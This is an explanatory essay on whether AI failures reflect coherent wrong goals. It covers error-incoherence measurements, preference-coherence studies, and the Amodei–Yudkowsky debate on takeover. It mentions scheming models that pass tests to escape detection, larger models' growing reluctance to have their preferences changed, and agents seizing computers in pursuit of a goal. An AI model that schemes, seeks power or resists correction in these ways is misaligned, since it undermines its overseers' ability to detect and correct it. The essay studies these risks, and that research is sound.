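If training did give models a simple wrong goal, their failures should point in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether failures look like this by asking models the same questions at least 30 times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

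The arithmetic is easiest to see for a question with four options, of which A is correct. This table uses squared error, one of the versions the team tried:

| How often the model picks each option | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| A 40%, the others 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

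The measure distinguishes the two models in the middle rows, which are both right 40% of the time, though one keeps making the same mistake and the other answers at random. A drawback is that the model in the last row gets the highest score in the table because it fails rarely, even though it has only one kind of failure.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared short and long attempts at the same question. Even then, the long attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

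Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

A simpler experiment addressed the question of goals more directly. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

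They expect the failures of advanced AIs on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of the wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence. If bias² and variance are equal, averaging four independent answers cuts it from 0.5 to 0.2. But an agent acting in the world usually can't take each step four times and average the results.

The paper also describes a limit to its optimistic conclusion that matters a great deal for value specifications. Bias can come from a failure of inner or outer alignment, but the tasks all had clear right answers, so outer failures were negligible. If the objective were faulty, greater capability would not reduce the error it causes. For example, suppose the faulty objective contributes 0.01 to total error and variance contributes 0.09. If a better model cuts the variance to 0.001, total error falls from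 0.1 to 0.011, but the objective's share rises from 10% to 91%.

### What the critics said

*The Hot Mess of AI* drew several critical replies. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. By this measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, and so is a broken model that always gives the same answer. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be at least 99.9% incoherent, even though it rarely failed. Another reader added that the best strategy in many games is to randomize, so a perfect player could score as incoherent.

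The same critique argues that the results on model size mostly support the opposite conclusion. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The critique also says that the small networks that failed to reach the bottom of the bowl lacked ability, so their errors are not evidence of what goals a capable system would have.

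The finding about length has problems too. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that inconsistent errors have several causes, which need different remedies.

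A reply from the researchers' side conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. A later version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, defended the general approach. He expects measured trends in the kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, and he thinks a system with tiny bias and larger variance would be much better to have.

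One defender of the results argued that if AIs become highly competent before they acquire the right goals, their failures should be consistent, because a competent agent with a wrong goal still knows what it is trying to do. Inconsistent failures are then some evidence against AIs developing in that order. This seems right for systems that aren't hiding anything, but a scheming model would also try to answer a test correctly, so the experiment can't distinguish it from a friendly one.

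### Whether larger models have more coherent preferences

Another way to look for goals is to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, repeating the questions with the options in both orders.

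They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Each event gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. If two events have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should prefer the first 84% of the time.

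The fit improved as models became larger. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If every choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, but fewer than 1% did for the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

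These results can be consistent with *The Hot Mess of AI* because the two studies measured different things. Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to one question scatter around their average. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to each question and tested whether the resulting preferences fit together across questions. Combining answers removes much of the scatter, as averaging did in Hägele and colleagues' study. A model can therefore have orderly preferences on average and still act on them erratically.

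Coherent preferences also need not be simple. The fitted function gives each of the 500 events its own average and variance, so it uses about 1,000 numbers. Its success shows that the preferences can be put in order, but not whether a short principle explains that order. Some of the preferences it revealed look more like accidents of training than principles. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly.

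The shape of these preferences is somewhat reassuring. When the team varied the quantity of a good, the utilities often fitted a logarithm closely, so each extra unit counted for less than the one before. In the earlier example with two attributes, a wrongly weighted proxy was disastrous because this property had been lost.

Two other trends are more worrying. Larger models had more similar preferences, perhaps because they learned from overlapping data, so a mistake in one could well appear in others. They were also less willing to accept future changes to the preferences they held most strongly. This would fit value conservatism, although the researchers stress that it doesn't show present models resisting such changes. All of this evidence comes from stated choices between short sentences, which may not predict what a model would do with real power.

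### One goal or many

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the classic case for AI takeover has a hidden assumption, that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". His company's research had instead found them to be psychologically complex. He still takes the danger seriously. In his more moderate version of the worry, models will show many odd behaviours, some of them focused and persistent, and some of those destructive.

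Yudkowsky replied that the argument never depended on a single goal. According to *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on the essay, he said that a superintelligence pursuing paperclips and staples, or a hundred different goals, would produce the same result as one pursuing only paperclips. Writers use one goal because it makes the mechanics easier to explain.

Having many goals does not by itself protect people. Suppose an AI has 100 equally weighted goals, each with logarithmic returns, and so gives each goal 1% of all available resources. People get 1%, which could be an enormous amount, if human welfare is one of the goals, and nothing if it isn't. Adding goals helps people only by improving the chance that one of them is something people need.

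Amodei also doubts that models pursue their goals by working out which actions would best achieve them, and the reply does not answer this part of his claim. One commenter contrasts two programming agents. The first tries to maximize the probability that a piece of software gets written, so it has some reason to seize more computers. The second has simply learned to do the things that produce good code, and it could understand the argument for seizing computers without being motivated to act on it. Another writer suggests that an AI's wants might vary with its circumstances, in which case it might abandon a plan for taking over halfway through.

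The commentary predicts that this kind of complexity will disappear. It argues that models are psychologically complex because of their limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would act closer to optimally whatever its goals were. Because power is useful for almost any goal, it argues, a complicated set of aims would lead to much the same behaviour as a simple one. Others argue that even if somebody builds a capable AI that doesn't reason this way, a competitor could build a stronger one that does.

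The disagreement is therefore mostly about how an AI's way of choosing actions changes as it becomes more capable. Present models provide evidence for both sides. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, the largest models chose their favourite option in most open-ended questions, more often than smaller models did but far from every time. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to train agents that keep working toward a goal through long tasks.

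A psychologically complex character can still go wrong all at once if its traits depend on something they share. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the models had learned many human traits, but a little training on bad medical advice turned much of their behaviour in one direction.
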